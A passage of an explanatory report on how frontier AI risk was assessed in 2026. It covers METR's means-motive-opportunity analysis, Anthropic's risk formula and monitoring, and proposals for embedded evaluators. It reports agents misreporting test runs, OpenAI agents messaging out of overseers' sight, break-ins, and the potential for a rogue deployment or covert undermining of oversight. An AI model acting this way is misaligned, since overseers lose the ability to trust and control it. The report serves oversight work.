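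METR sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). These correspond closely to the three arguments in a safety case, where a developer can argue that its agents lack the means (inability), the motive (trust) or the opportunity (control).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. If that is right, none of the three arguments was enough to confidently rule out a small rogue deployment at these companies in early 2026. The main obstacle to a larger danger was the agents' limited ability, which METR expected to become a substantially smaller obstacle within months. By July, OpenAI's test agents were exchanging messages without the knowledge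 of the leaders who handled the crash the agents caused.

METR disclosed how much the companies could influence what the public learned. Any of them could have left the pilot without this being made public, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. All four stayed, but if a company is missing from a later report on these terms, readers will not know whether it declined, left after seeing its results or was never invited. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

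METR imposed some of the restraint itself. It depends on good relations with the companies, so it set a relatively high bar for challenging their redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader who commented on the summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. But no company had the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, and METR stood by its conclusions.

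### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", up from "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covers the period to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began searching its cyber evaluations for incidents. It deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was somewhat more capable overall.

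Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims and gives safeguards a much larger role than before. It includes separate claims about how likely the safeguards are to prevent catastrophic harm, and an appendix on monitoring, sandboxes, code review and programs that block suspicious actions.

The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. Some of it is known, because people have already seen examples. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, or it may depend on context and appear only in particular ones. For each kind, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, explains, Anthropic multiplies three factors. Adding the results gives the total:

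Risk = Σ P × H × U

Here P is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic assigned verbal ratings instead of numbers, but invented figures for the billing agent show how the calculation works:

| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
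| Known: the agent sometimes claims to have run tests that it skipped | 100% | $2,000 | 10% | $200 |
| Unknown, in particular situations | 5% | $100,000 | 10% | $500 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | $10,000,000 | 50% | $5,000 |

The total is $5,700, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from pervasive misalignment, the least likely row. Halving U in the other two rows would reduce the total by only $350. If pervasive misalignment were ten times as likely as the company thought, the total would rise to $50,700. The result therefore depends mostly on the probability of the case where the safeguards are weakest, and nobody can measure that probability well.

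Anthropic rates its safeguards as "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. For that case, it relies mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. This depends on its further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. Anthropic admits that if the models have such capabilities, many of its other claims fail.

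### How well the safeguards argument holds up

Part of the August case for safeguards is that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe, and Anthropic would need to catch only one attempt. If a monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts (1 − 0.8²⁰).

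But attempts by one model are unlikely to be independent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the monitor cannot detect this kind of misbehaviour, the chance of catching at least one attempt falls to about 89 per cent, and even a thousand attempts would not raise it above 90 per cent. This is the same common-cause problem that affects layers of safeguards. Somebody must also act on the alarm, which did not always happen at OpenAI in 2026.

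Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would notice the attempts, because it had missed its own agents' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. He also rejected the claim that safeguards were somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment. He argued that if such misalignment existed, it would have escaped every test so far, so there would be little reason to expect the safeguards to catch it later.

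Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's argument that its list of routes to catastrophe, now eight, was sufficient. He replied that preparing for eight dangers shows little about a developer's readiness for a ninth, because the eight are not a random sample. Most of the harm in the events at OpenAI, for example, was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals, whereas Anthropic's threat model concentrated on intentional harm. Mowshowitz still thought several of the main claims were probably true of the current models, and he welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed.

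According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims taken together implied a "very low" risk, but the company changed the rating to "low" because its uncertainty had grown. That is more cautious than reporting "very low", but a reader cannot tell how much more evidence of danger it would take to reach the next rating.

The same report disclosed that a safeguard had not been running. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the filters were off from then until April 2026 for 133 million of contractors' chats. These filters guard against misuse, so the lapse does not bear directly on the misalignment rating. But no calculation of how well the filters work would have revealed it, so a safety case that relies on a safeguard also needs evidence that the safeguard is switched on wherever the case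 assumes it is.

### METR's judgement in October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August argument. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

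The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not independently investigate the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

This judgement undercuts any claim that control measures are already sufficient. If the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is little evidence of whether the measures work. The measures may have stopped smaller harms, and they might stop some attempts by a more capable model, but nobody has shown that they would stop enough of them. A developer that cites its low rating as proof that its safeguards are sufficient would be crediting them with a result of its models' limited abilities.

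An argument from limited capability also has to be renewed with each model, which requires good measurements. The full title of METR's November survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The same problem affects the section of Anthropic's report on AI that speeds up research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

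A higher rating doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything specific. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One concerns the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value while the methods are new, because a badly chosen threshold could stop harmless work, but it also lets a company decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the result.

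### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's reviewers had depended largely on what Anthropic chose to send them. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were receiving almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a workspace, according to Kanehiro Akinai's report for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

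Preparing material for outsiders can help a company discover incidents itself. Anthropic's staff came across the transcripts that revealed its fourth incident while gathering material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The first results of the new access also showed its limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and some safety advocates share it, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

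*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. This differs from bank supervision, to which Amodei had compared the plan, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

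METR's record is a partial answer to this criticism. Its reviewers have published significant objections to each of Anthropic's three reports on sabotage or misalignment, and their questions led the company to correct the first report. But they have agreed with the overall rating each time, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if they concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

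Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because auditors need a standard to check against, and companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and better access for evaluators does not provide them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue over it and develop standards.

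In November 2026, two proposals would have legally required evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Government evaluators would meet Gyges's objection about revocable access, because a company could not remove them at will, but they would still need the methods that Cotra thinks are missing.

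David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase can mean that established companies shape the rules to burden their competitors, or that regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. Companies that already employ large safety teams would find rules on testing and evaluation easier to follow, although a law that covered only the most capable models would spare most small firms. Close contact with a company's staff could also make government evaluators more sympathetic to it, which is similar to what Gyges fears will happen to METR. Congress could reduce both dangers by limiting the law to the largest developers and rotating evaluators between them. Most of the draft act's measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the period from Anthropic's pilot report to METR's October review.
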